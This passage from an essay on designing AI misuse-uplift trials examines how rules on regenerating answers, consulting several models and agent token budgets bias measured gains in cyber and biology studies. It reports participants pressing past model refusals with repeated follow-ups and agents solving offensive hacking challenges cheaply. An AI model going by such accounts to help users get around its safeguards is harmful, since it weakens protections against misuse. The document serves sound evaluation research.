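| Each wrong guess carries a 30% chance of a ban | 43% |
| Two guesses only | 36% |
| One guess only | 20% |

Where she risks a ban, her chance of winning more than doubles if she uses up to five answers instead of one, but her chance of being banned rises from 24% to 52%. Carnegie Mellon CyLab's *Skill or Shortcut?* describes real contestants who took that risk by using AI agents in a 2026 competition. The logs contain many wrong flags submitted faster than anyone could type them, and the organisers disqualified some of the people responsible for this kind of automated activity.

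The 47-point gap between the top and bottom of the table probably overstates how much a ban on regenerating answers would hurt performance. When the website rejects a word, the player can tell the model and ask what else it might be, which gives her another try without resampling. Only a rule as strict as Ana's, which allows one answer per question, would prevent this.

Some cyber tasks have no flag to confirm that an answer is correct. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh et al., 2025) tested 58 people on defensive tasks with help from a language model. The help reduced false alarms among the 34 who looked for scam emails, and it reduced missed intrusions among the 24 who looked for signs of a break-in. Outside an experiment, a person who sorts emails may never learn that she misjudged one. If two models disagree about an email, she has to rely on her own judgment to choose between them,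 like a novice in a biology trial.

### Meta's trial of 2024

Human experiments on AI and hacking date back to at least June 2023, when the Atlantic Council had participants with different amounts of experience complete cyber war games. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), which covers Meta's security tests of its Llama 3 models, describes a larger experiment with 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Everyone spent an hour on a practice machine with a search engine, then an hour on a different machine with a search engine and Llama 3 405B. The researchers divided each exercise into four phases and counted how many phases people completed.

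The 31 novices completed 32 of 124 possible phases without Llama 3 405B and 39 with it. None finished all four phases in either hour. The 31 experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts). Llama 3 405B is now an old model, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

The design also made the results hard to interpret, because the AI hour always came second. Novices may have completed more phases in that hour because they had just practised for an hour, but some participants may have felt rushed if the session ran over into a scheduled meeting. Wan and colleagues randomised which machine people attacked first, which stops a difference in difficulty between the machines from distorting the comparison but does not control for practice or hurry. They could have given half the participants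 the model in the first hour, though those people might then have used what they learned from it in the hour without it. Separate arms would have avoided this carry-over but required more people.

Wan and colleagues banned language models in the first hour. In the second, participants had an unmoderated version of the model in a chat window and didn't know which model it was. They could copy text between the chat and the practice machine, and the researchers gave no guidance on how much to use the model. Wan and colleagues mention no rule about regenerating answers or opening another company's chatbot during that hour.

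An hour would have given participants time to ask again. One reply that the researchers reproduce took 37 seconds to generate, so five like it would take about three minutes, plus reading time. But one participant was reluctant to interrupt long replies because they thought the observers would want the complete text. Being watched might similarly discourage people from regenerating answers.

After the session, 22 of the 31 novices said they had learned faster with the model. However, participants' sense of how much it had helped them reach their goals had almost no relationship to the time they saved (correlation 0.04). Asking people at the end of a trial whether a second answer helped them would probably be just as uninformative.

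### A randomised trial with newer models

There seem to be few controlled trials of people using more recent models for offensive cyber tasks. The main one is reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI on three chains of tasks, each representing a complete operation.

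AI generally had no statistically significant effect on whether participants finished a chain. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains in either arm, so a benefit from extra answers would be detectable there only if it were very large.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. The researchers think it gave them some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, though this was not significant either. Comparing only finishers can also mislead if AI enables slower people to finish.

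The researchers tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their summary of the trial, they do not say whether each participant could compare answers from several models or was in a group with access to only one. They also do not say whether participants could regenerate answers.

Participants could at least ask follow-up questions. Half of those with AI met a refusal, and 40% of those refused (about one in five of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-ups. If the trial had allowed only one query per question, these participants would often have had no answer, and the result would have depended more on the models' safeguards and less on their knowledge.

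### One novice with an agent

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one undergraduate for almost a year as she learned to solve capture-the-flag puzzles with CAI, an agent framework that connects language models to security software. She had about six years' experience operating computer systems but had never tried such puzzles. She practised on one competition, then attempted five puzzles from a national Austrian competition. The researchers compared her results with those reported in a survey by 29 people who had attempted the Austrian competition.

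She solved four of the five puzzles. In the table, an attempt is a strategy that she or a survey respondent tried without success.

| Puzzle | Failed attempts: student | Failed attempts: survey average | Hours: student | Hours: survey average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed | 19 | 4.4 | 7 | 1.8 |
| Cyber-Gateway | 5 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Nokia | 5 | 2.7 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 60-seconds-to-flag | 10 | 5.0 | 4 | 7.7 |
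| KDF_Dream (not solved) | 20 | 2.3 | 10 | 3.3 |

On every puzzle she tried more strategies than the average respondent and spent less time on each, between 12 and 30 minutes. One would expect this when an agent makes attempts easy and the person can see at once whether they succeeded. The approach has limits, since she failed 20 times in ten hours on KDF_Dream and did not solve it.

One student's results cannot establish how much the agent helped her, let alone how much it would help other novices. She is also one of the paper's two authors, and her technical background may have made the tool easier for her to learn. The survey respondents reported their own times and attempts, and only four had tried each of the last two puzzles in the table. Only 31% of respondents had no experience with AI tools for this kind of work, so they were not a group without AI. Schachner and Wachter acknowledge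 the limits of a single case and chose not to run significance tests.

### What competitions add

Competitions have far more participants but usually let people decide how to use AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the 95 people in a 24-hour university contest. The researchers provided an assistant with a range of open and commercial models and recorded 2,299 messages, about 56 per person.

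The messages contain rare direct evidence that people ask again without being told to. Less expert users often went "answer shopping", repeating their prompts to get a better reply. Tang and colleagues describe this strategy as low-risk but rarely successful. Repeating prompts may not cause the poor results, because people who are already stuck have more reason to do it. But the less expert users also wrote vaguer prompts, and new answers do little to make up for missing detail, as with the incomplete medical questions in Bean and colleagues' experiment.

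In another student competition, teams could chat with a model, build an agent or do both. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) report in *AI In Cybersecurity Education* that teams that used agents, alone or alongside chat, completed more of the challenges that needed repeated testing. Stronger teams may have been more likely to build agents, so this doesn't show that agents caused the difference. The organisers required logs of the whole process and gave no points for a correct flag that could not be explained from the log. They did this because a flag alone cannot show whether a success came from the model or from the person steering it.

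The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used agents with 958 human-only teams in a November 2025 contest. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, the company's report, puts the agent teams' solve rate at 3.2 times that of human-only teams across all active participants, but only 1.7 times as high among teams that had completed a challenge. Much of the larger figure may therefore come from human-only teams that hardly took part. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that less skilled teams had weaker outcomes with AI, whereas novices seemed to gain more in RAND's trial. RAND's random assignment makes its comparison fairer, but the difference it found is too uncertain to settle which group gains more.

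Only one of the five studies with usable information about access randomly assigned people to have AI or not:

| Study | AI provided | Regenerating answers | Who had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | One chatbot, name withheld | Not stated | Everyone, in the second hour |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Five models; choice per person not stated in the summary | Not stated in the summary; follow-ups allowed | Half, at random |
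| Schachner and Wachter | One agent framework with models from two companies | No limit on attempts stated | One student |
| Tang and colleagues | One assistant with many models | Repeated prompts allowed | Everyone in the study |
| Xi and colleagues | Chat, agents or both | Some agents retried automatically | Every team |

### Agents that try again by themselves

An agent keeps working until it finds the flag or uses up its token allowance. If a participant types one request and comes back an hour later, the agent may have made dozens of attempts. In Xi and colleagues' competition, students in the beginners' track favoured simple agents that review a failed attempt and then retry. A rule against regenerating answers would not prevent these retries, just as it does not prevent sampling inside products like Deep Think.

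An agent's token allowance can greatly affect its performance. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated networks, which take 32 and seven steps to complete. Raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of the gains levelling off. The person running the agent needs no particular expertise to raise the allowance. An agent can spend the extra tokens on one long attempt or on several short ones, so the improvement does not come only from retrying. Two trials could both allow one query per task but give participants very different amounts of help if their agents had different token allowances, so a trial that uses agents has to report the allowance as part of its access rule.

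Repeated attempts by agents may also not be independent. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the same system. Counting this as a success for the later model would overstate its ability. To measure what another attempt adds, researchers have to restore the system to its original state before each one.

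### Why testing agents alone is not enough

Sperisen and colleagues retested the challenges from RAND's human trial using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, although most people with 2025 chatbots had failed to solve the harder ones in eight hours. The researchers gave it plain instructions that required no real knowledge of security, and stepped in only when a process hung. The models were newer than those in the human trial and could also act on the system directly, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from automatic retries.

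Tang and colleagues likewise ran agents on the puzzles in their contest, combining four agent designs with three Claude models. The best of these 12 combinations cost $96 to run and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams. Picking the best of 12 results afterwards is a way of benefiting from several tries. Someone who did not know in advance which combination would do best should expect a lower score, unless they ran all 12.

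Neither experiment measures uplift, because neither tested how well people do with these agents. An agent's own score is a poor substitute, since people may give it too little information or interrupt it when it is doing well. They may also help it when it gets stuck, since Tang and colleagues found that some puzzles hard for agents were manageable for people, and vice versa. AISI gives a similar reason for calling its tests of the length of tasks AI can complete "inexact predictors of performance".

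A strong result from an agent alone can still be a useful warning. If an agent completes a task after one plain instruction, a determined actor who can install it may need little else for that task. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that the challenges in RAND's trial are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. This inference is reasonable, though they did not test it on novices. A new human trial with the same challenges might mainly measure whether participants can set up the software.

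Sperisen and colleagues therefore recommend harder tests, with defenders who can notice an attack and respond. Defenders would also make extra answers less useful, because a failed attempt could alert them and end the exercise. An agent that needs twenty tries to break into an unguarded practice machine might be stopped after two if the machine were defended.

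## Judging how far a restriction understates the gain

Zhang and colleagues criticise single-model trials for overlooking what people could do with several models. Their criticism is part of a longer argument that also applies to bans on regenerating answers:

1. A determined actor would ask again and compare models.
2. Doing so would improve the actor's results.
3. The trial's participants would also have done so if the rules had allowed it.
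4. A trial that forbids it therefore finds too small a gain.

A ban on regenerating answers can lead a trial to understate the gain only if the trial imposed one. The reports on the OpenAI, RAND and Los Alamos trials don't mention regenerating answers, so their results may not need correcting for such a ban.

How participants would have behaved without the restriction matters less than the list suggests. If only a few of them would have asked again, lifting a ban on doing so would barely raise the trial's result, although a determined actor who always asks again would gain the full benefit. A more generous rule would leave most of the understatement in place, because it would come from participants' habits.

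### Would a determined actor ask again?

Researchers cannot observe real attackers in a trial, so the evidence is indirect. One approach is to compare the effort a task requires with the effort people are willing to make. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) does this to judge whether safeguards would deter novices. The developer estimates how long a harmful project would take and what share of novices would be willing to spend that long. By this reasoning, the few minutes a second answer takes would hardly deter someone prepared to work for months.

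But determination does not make people doubt a fluent answer, and without doubts they have no reason to ask again. An actor may also avoid other companies' models because each additional company might notice suspicious questions.

A determined actor is also only one kind of threat. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that the definition of uplift should follow from an explicit model of the risk, and give the example of a lone person with little skill and few resources who wants to cause a public disturbance. Such a person might well give up sooner, in which case a restricted trial would come closer to measuring the uplift they would get in practice.

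### Would asking again help?

On benchmarks of individual questions, regenerating answers and consulting several models usually raise scores by a few points, but sometimes lower them. To measure the effect on a whole project, researchers would have to randomly assign participants with AI access to a group that may do these things or a group that may not. No such trial seems to have been published.

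There are good reasons to expect little or no benefit from extra answers. Models share many errors, so a second answer that agrees with the first may only make a novice more confident in a mistake. If the answers conflict, she may choose the wrong one. Extra answers also can't make up for a lack of practical skill or missing materials. Comparing answers takes time, too. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, participants with AI sent about 23 prompts in each four-hour session. Spending five minutes on a second opinion for every prompt would have taken nearly half the session, though checking one answer in five would have taken only about 23 minutes.

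These objections are strongest for novices doing hands-on work against a deadline. They are weaker for computer tasks, where people can often test several answers quickly, and for people who have months to learn which model to trust. Lack of practice is also temporary. Once a person has mastered the technique, wrong advice may become the main reason for failure, and a second answer would then help more than it did during an eight-week trial.

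### Would participants have asked again?

The best evidence on this comes from trials with generous rules, where people often leave useful options unused. Hong and colleagues let participants upload photographs for the models to analyse and covered this feature in the training before the trial, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. Some students in Tang and colleagues' hacking contest did repeat their prompts without being told to, so at least a few participants in other trials would probably do the same.

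Experience may change these habits. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who worked at an AI company, expected little uplift for a novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. A trial that lifts every restriction but recruits people new to generative AI may therefore understate what an experienced user could gain.

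### Conditions that make the gain look too large

Even if an access rule lowers a trial's result, the result may still be too high overall, because other conditions can raise it. Hong and colleagues' trial had several of these:

| Condition in the trial | Why AI's effect may be smaller elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Models had no safety classifiers | Refusals may block answers or waste time |
| Participants had an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials | Many people could not get these |
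| Participants did not have to join the tasks into one workflow, and some tasks were simpler than real ones | A complete project offers more ways to fail |
| Neither group could email anyone or post questions in forums | People without AI could ask a person instead |
| Everyone had four hours of training in using language models | Untrained people may get less out of them |

The supplied laboratory could have the largest effect. Suppose success rises from 5% to 15% in a trial where everyone has a laboratory, but only one person in ten could get one outside the trial. The rates outside would then be 0.5% and 1.5%, and the gain would be 1 percentage point instead of 10, although the risk ratio would still be 3. Hong and colleagues left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so they could not measure whether AI helps with those steps. If it does, the gain outside the trial would be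 larger than calculated here.

Removing safeguards is a flaw only if readers mistake the result for the effect of the public product. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, developers estimate the risk without safeguards, then work out how much the safeguards reduce it. The reduction may be small. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, and the notes of 89.6% of their participants with AI showed no difficulty getting past them. This is weak evidence, since people don't write down every difficulty. In RAND's cyber trial, half of the participants with AI met a refusal.

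*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* reports that repeated experiments in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals. A first trial that finds a large gain may therefore overstate it, even if the trial's access rule was strict.

Some conditions other than the access rule also lower the measured gain. Hong and colleagues forbade participants to study the subject between sessions, which a determined actor would surely do. Trials also test only one or a few routes to a goal, and one person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others. The upward and downward biases may not cancel out, and counting them does not show which direction dominates, because one bias can outweigh all the rest.

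### The gain from one model and the gain from all of them

Whether a single-model trial understates the gain also depends on which gain the reader wants to know. These invented success rates are for the same people doing the same task:

| AI available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only the internet | 5% |
| Model A | 15% |
| Every model except A | 14% |
| Every model, including A | 18% |

*Total uplift* is the gain from all the AI systems a person could use, compared with using none. Here it is 18% minus 5%, or 13 percentage points. *Marginal uplift* is the gain from adding one model to the systems already available. For model A, it is 18% minus 14%, or 4 points.

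A trial that compares A with the internet finds a gain of 10 points. Because of the restriction, this result understates the total uplift by 3 points and overstates A's marginal uplift by 6 points.

If one group has only A and the other has every model except A, the difference is 1 point. This understates A's marginal uplift, because people outside the trial could use A together with the others. Reflection AI's comparison of its new model with a single rival had the same limitation.

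The marginal figure of 4 points is relevant to deciding whether to release A, as long as the other models remain available. The total of 13 points is more useful for questions about society's exposure, such as how much to spend on defences. Neither figure gives the absolute risk, which also depends on how many people try and how much harm a success would do.

A's marginal contribution could rise from 4 points to as much as 10 without any change to A, if the other companies withdrew their models or added effective safeguards. This matters most if A is an open-weight model, because its developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparisons with other models as a way to measure marginal risk, but calls it a "slippery slope" to make open-weight releases depend on those comparisons.

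Small marginal gains can also add up. Suppose every developer refuses to release a model that adds more than 5 percentage points to the success rate possible with existing tools, and six new models each add 4. All six could be released, but together they would raise the success rate from 5% to 29%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern and finds that developers do not consistently state whether their baselines include existing AI. A fixed baseline without modern AI would show the total rise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says fixed standards are consistent and clear but could hold back a developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards.

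Measuring marginal uplift is also hard in practice. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that a company often lacks the information to judge a competitor's model and its safeguards. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing tools and models.

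In the table, A's marginal uplift is smaller than its gain over the internet because A and the other models provide much of the same help. It could instead be larger, since research has found that combinations of models can enable misuse that one model alone does not. If all the models together raised success to 27% instead of 18%, adding A to the other models would raise success by 13 points, compared with the 10 points A alone adds over the internet. A single-model trial would then understate both the total and the marginal uplift.

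### Putting a range on a restricted result

A restriction that lowers the measured gain matters most when a trial finds little or no effect, because the restriction may be the reason. It also matters when the result falls just below a threshold for action. If a restricted trial still finds a large gain, as Anthropic's 2026 trial with biologists did using one model, lifting the restriction would probably not change the conclusion that AI helps.

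After judging the likely direction of the bias, a reader can estimate its size. Suppose that 10 of 200 people succeed with the internet alone, and 30 of 200 succeed with one answer per question from a model. The gain is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 16. Suppose researchers then read the records of the 170 people who failed with AI and ask the same model each of their questions ten more times.

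| Main reason for failure | People | Could a fresh answer have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice but poor technique | 100 | No |
| Wrong advice that the model repeated every time | 40 | No |
| Wrong advice that the model gave only sometimes | 30 | Perhaps |

Fresh answers would have helped at most the 30 people in the last row to succeed. They are 15% of the AI group, so the gain could have been as high as 25 points. Some people who succeeded might also have swapped a right answer for a wrong one. If 4 had done so and none of the 30 had succeeded, the gain would have been 8 points. For a middle estimate, one might assume that 10 of the 30 would have chosen the better answer and finished the task and that 4 others would have been misled, which gives a gain of 13 points.

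The range from 8 to 25 points does not account for chance variation, which in a trial of this size is about 6 points either way. It also assumes that each failure had one main cause. Someone who got better advice might still have failed later through poor technique, so the true figure is probably well below 25.

To account for participants comparing models, researchers would also put the questions from the middle row of the table to other models. If those models gave the right advice to 20 of the 40 people, the upper limit would rise by another 10 points, to 35. The range is wide, but it shows that the next thing to investigate is how often people would recognise the better answer.

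Taking the extreme value of every assumption can make a range too wide to be useful. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes an alternative for estimating overall risk. Experts give a range of plausible values for each uncertain quantity, and a computer repeatedly draws one value from each range and combines them. The results show which totals are likely as well as which are possible. The same method would work here, but it would not correct a poor guess about people's behaviour.

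Readers should keep their estimated range separate from what the researchers measured. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stating a result with its population, access condition, comparison and time period, and adding that any broader claim needs more evidence. In the invented trial, the researchers measured a 10-point gain for untrained people who had one answer per question, compared with similar people who had only the internet. The 13-point gain for people who may ask again is an estimate that depends on the assumptions above.

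### What a model's own score can add

A model-alone baseline, the score of a model working without a human participant, can also help show how much a restriction might matter. Suppose novices with a model answer 25% of a set of cookery questions correctly, while the model on its own gets 40% right with one answer and 45% with a vote over 20 answers. On 70% of the questions, at least one of the 20 answers is right.

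The novices would have gained 15 points by copying the model's first answer, and voting would have added 5 more. Only someone who could recognise a right answer among wrong ones could have gained the further 25 points, from 45% to 70%. If coverage had been 46%, even someone who recognised every right answer would have gained only 6 points over copying the first one, so a ban on regenerating answers would have made little difference. Researchers can do this check after a trial without recruiting anyone, as long as the model is still available.

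A person using the model could score even higher than 70%. Someone who always recognised a right answer would score 70% from the 20 samples alone. On the remaining questions, she might find the answer in a cookbook, combine two answers that are each half right, or give the model a detail it lacked. If she solved one in ten of those, she would reach 73%. Zhang and colleagues' participants scored higher than the best single model on one set of very hard questions, though the set was too small to prove much.

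The model's score also depends on how researchers test it. On most of their tests, Zhang and colleagues gave the models no worked examples, and on the long virology exercise they scored refusals as zero. Better prompts, more attempts or access to tools might have raised those scores.

The comparison is even less exact for physical work, because a beginner may tear the dough even when a model correctly describes every fold of a croissant in all 20 answers.

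## Designing a trial that measures the effect

To measure what regenerated answers and additional models contribute, researchers have to assign those permissions at random, as they already do with access to AI. They should decide what the result is for before they choose the permissions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives the same advice about automated tests in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), because the purpose affects every later choice.

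| Decision | Groups to compare |
|---|---|
| How much to spend on defences against AI misuse | Internet only; every available model |
| Whether to release a new model | Every existing model; the same models plus the new one |
| Whether the result of a one-answer trial needs correcting | One model without regenerating; the same model with it |
| Whether an aggregation tool adds a risk of its own | Several models; the same models with the tool |

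The comparisons in the top two rows measure total and marginal uplift. The bottom two don't require an internet-only arm, because everyone in them has AI. Leaving that arm out saves money, but the trial then can't show how much AI helps overall.

METR points out that companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is too short for a long trial. It proposes running in-depth trials perhaps twice a year and using benchmarks in between. A trial of access rules would fit that schedule, since an estimate of what a second answer adds could help people interpret several restricted trials, at least until models change too much. METR limits the proposal to releases that a company can partly reverse, for example by tightening safeguards later, which excludes open-weight models.

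### What official guidance requires

Official texts contain little about human trials, but their rules for getting the best performance out of a model apply to the same problem. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code for general-purpose AI that developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. It defines elicitation as technical work that enhances a model's capabilities so that evaluators can measure the full range "that can likely be attained".

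Appendix 3.2 of the Code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets two minimum standards for testing. Developers must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as relevant misuse actors could, and they must test the model the way people are expected to use it, including the software and tools around it. The European Commission cites the second standard in its guidance on agents, so a chat window alone may be a poor test of a model that people will mostly run as an agent.

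The appendix lists rate limits, tools, prompts and the computing power spent on an answer among the things to adjust. It doesn't mention regenerating answers, but the standard seems broad enough to cover it. If a developer's risk scenario involves someone who would ask a question five times and check a rival's model, a trial with one answer per question doesn't match how that person would use the models, and other tests would have to cover what the trial leaves out.

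*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the American standards agency NIST, recommends maximising a model's performance and, if an attacker could put in more effort than the evaluators did, allowing for that gap when interpreting the result. By that standard, a trial may restrict regeneration or the use of several models as long as the researchers state the restriction and estimate its effect. NIST also suggests that teams testing safeguards make up for missing time or expertise with extra access or a simpler task. Similarly, an uplift trial could give novices an answer-aggregation tool that a determined actor might take weeks to build.

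More recent guidance focuses on automated tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces a draft on benchmarks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes human uplift trials from its document and refers readers to RAND for advice on them.

Developers already allow models several attempts when testing them alone. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compares what developers report and includes biological and related results scored as "pass@5", meaning coverage with five answers. It would be odd to allow a model five attempts in those tests but not specify whether trial participants may ask it for a second answer.

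### Choosing the arms

A full trial would have five arms, each with more access than the one before:

| Arm | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Internet only | Nothing (the starting point) |
| One model, one answer per question | The model's first answer |
| One model, used freely | Follow-up questions and regenerated answers |
| Several models, used freely | Cross-model comparison, and perhaps a better model |
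| Several models with an aggregation tool | Software that collects and combines the answers |

A trial that compares one answer per question with free use changes two things: whether participants can regenerate answers and whether they can ask follow-up questions. If participants with free use do better, the follow-up questions may be the reason. To isolate the effect of regenerating, researchers should let the restricted arm ask follow-up questions but not regenerate answers.

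Adding models causes a similar problem, because one of the new models may be better than the original. Suppose 17% of people succeed with model X, 14% with model Y, 11% with model Z, and 17% with all three. The additional models add nothing compared with X alone. But if researchers randomly give each person in the single-model arm X, Y or Z, that arm averages 14%, and people with all three do 3 points better. This gain is real, but it comes from finding the best model rather than from comparing answers. A trial meant to measure the effect of comparing answers should therefore give the single-model arm the best model, which researchers can identify by first testing each model alone.

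If this model-alone baseline shows that fresh answers hardly raise coverage on those tasks, the trial can also drop an arm. The baseline has a margin of error because it depends on a limited set of questions. NIST tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and reports that mixed models, a statistical method that can separate variation between questions from other variation, often measure this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

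### Permitting, teaching or building in

Permitting participants to regenerate answers, teaching them to do it, and giving them software that does it automatically are three different treatments. In the earlier invented example, asking again added 20 points for those who did it, but permission added only 6 points on average because only 30% of participants asked again. Assuming the same benefit for each person, the average gain would be 14 points if a lesson persuaded 70% to ask again, and 20 points if software did it for everyone.

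The gains probably wouldn't rise in proportion. People who ask again only because a teacher told them to may read the second answer carelessly, and people who never wanted five answers may ignore four of them. Simply allowing participants to get more answers is the right treatment for predicting what ordinary users will do with a new feature. Teaching them to do so, or building it into the tool, comes closer to what a determined actor would do.

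If one arm is taught to compare answers, the comparison arm should have a lesson of the same length on something else, such as asking follow-up questions. A lesson on comparing answers might also make people write better questions, which would help them even if they never asked a question twice. Hong and colleagues gave all their participants the same introduction before assigning them to arms. It avoided favouring any company's product and included exercises on spotting a model's false statements. A shared introduction makes the arms alike at the start, but a lesson meant for only one arm has to come after assignment.

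If researchers build regeneration or the use of several models into software, they have to decide what it displays. The software could show five answers side by side and let the participant choose, or it could return one combined answer that hides any disagreement, and a trial of one design is weak evidence about the other.

Pay can also make participants behave more like a determined actor. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. A further bonus for doing the task correctly would give participants a reason to doubt a fluent answer. NIST recommends this kind of incentive for teams that test safeguards.

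### Time, queries and new models

Every arm should have the same total time, including reading time. If some participants got extra time to make up for the time second opinions take, researchers couldn't tell whether the additional answers or the additional time had helped. If researchers suspect that the deadline is too tight for people to compare answers, they should extend it for everyone.

A limit on queries has a similar effect. With 30 queries, someone who asks everything three times can ask only ten different questions. Such a limit might be realistic if each query were expensive or risked attracting attention. Otherwise, the limit should be high enough that few people reach it. Hong and colleagues' participants averaged 23 prompts in a four-hour session, so a limit of 30 would probably have affected many of them, and a limit of 200 would have affected hardly any. For agents, the limit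 should be on tokens.

New models will probably appear during any long trial. METR counted four launches of leading models while its trial with Active Site was running. Researchers can keep the original models throughout, which gives a clear result about models that may be out of date by publication. They can also add each new model on release, which makes the treatment access to the best models available at the time. Either approach is defensible if they choose it in advance. If the trial compares access rules and two arms share a model, both arms have to receive any replacement for it on the same day.

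Another option is what METR calls a continuous trial, which keeps recruiting people as new models come out. Researchers would then have to randomise within each period. If most people in the restricted arm took part in March and most people in the free arm in September, better models could account for the whole difference between the arms.

### What to log

To see whether people compared answers, researchers need more specific records than token counts or screen time:

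| Record | What researchers can calculate |
|---|---|
| Time, model and exact version of each query | Whether people kept to the access rule |
| Whether a query is new, a follow-up or a repeat | How often people ask again |
| Each change of model on the same question | How often people seek a second opinion |
| Whether the two answers conflict | How often a second answer could matter |
| Which answer the person acted on, and whether it was right | How well people choose |

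If researchers record how often participants ask again and how well they choose among the answers, they can explain a small effect. If participants asked again on only 3% of questions, training or better software might help. If they asked again constantly but chose badly, more answers would not help.

Some of these records take work to produce. When a participant repeats a question in a new conversation, it looks like a new question, especially if she rewords it, so somebody has to match the two. Deciding whether two long answers conflict takes judgement. METR mentions how hard it is to search hundreds of pages for the places where models gave wrong advice. A language model could do the first sorting, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises checking any automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. The trial should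 hide which participants succeeded from any person or model that does the sorting.

It is harder to find out which answer a participant acted on, because she may not remember. Asking her after every question would remind her to compare answers, which would change the behaviour under study. A short question at the end of each task, worded identically in every arm, would interfere less.

### Why heavy and light users can't settle it

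Using these logs to compare people who regenerated often with people who rarely did, instead of running separate arms, can give a badly wrong estimate of the effect. Suppose regenerating has no effect at all, and strong participants succeed 40% of the time and weak ones 10%, however they use the model. If weak participants regenerate more because they get stuck more, people who regenerate often will succeed less often, and regenerating will look harmful.

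| Participants | Often regenerate | Rarely regenerate |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8 of 20 succeed | 32 of 80 succeed |
| Weak | 6 of 60 succeed | 4 of 40 succeed |
| All | 14 of 80 (17.5%) | 36 of 120 (30%) |

Regenerating appears to lower the success rate by 12.5 percentage points. If careful people were more likely to regenerate and to succeed, regenerating would appear to help instead. Researchers who have measured ability can compare participants of similar ability, but they can't do the same for traits they haven't measured, such as patience.

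Dropouts also distort the comparison. Someone who leaves in the second week has sent few queries and counts as a failure, which makes heavy use look beneficial. Hong and colleagues tested for a link between use and success using each person's average tokens per session, which partly avoids this problem but not the others.

An easy way to measure the effect of regenerating answers is to randomise a reminder. Suppose a trial lets everyone regenerate answers, but the software suggests it to a randomly chosen half. The reminder raises the share of people who regularly regenerate answers from 20% to 60%, and the success rate from 17% to 21%. The 4-point rise comes from the 40% of people whose habits changed, so regenerating answers raised their success rate by 4 ÷ 0.4, or 10 points. This calculation assumes that the reminder works only by making people regenerate answers. If it also prompts them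 to check a textbook, the 10 points include the effect of doing so.

### How many people

The number of participants depends mainly on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. By convention they plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is as large as they assume. They usually combine this with a two-sided 5% test, which would report a difference in one direction or the other 5% of the time if none existed. If p and q are the two success rates and m is their average, a standard formula for the number of people in each arm is:

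n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² ÷ (q − p)²

For 5% against 17%, m is 11% and the two terms in the square brackets are 0.867 and 0.366. The square of their sum is 1.52, and dividing that by 0.12² gives about 106 people per arm. For 17% against 25%, the terms are 1.129 and 0.482, and dividing the square of their sum by 0.08² gives about 406 people per arm.

| Possible comparison | Success rates | People per arm |
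|---|---|---|
| Internet only and one model | 5% and 17% | 106 |
| One model and freer access, large gain | 17% and 25% | 406 |
| One model and freer access, small gain | 17% and 20% | 2,629 |

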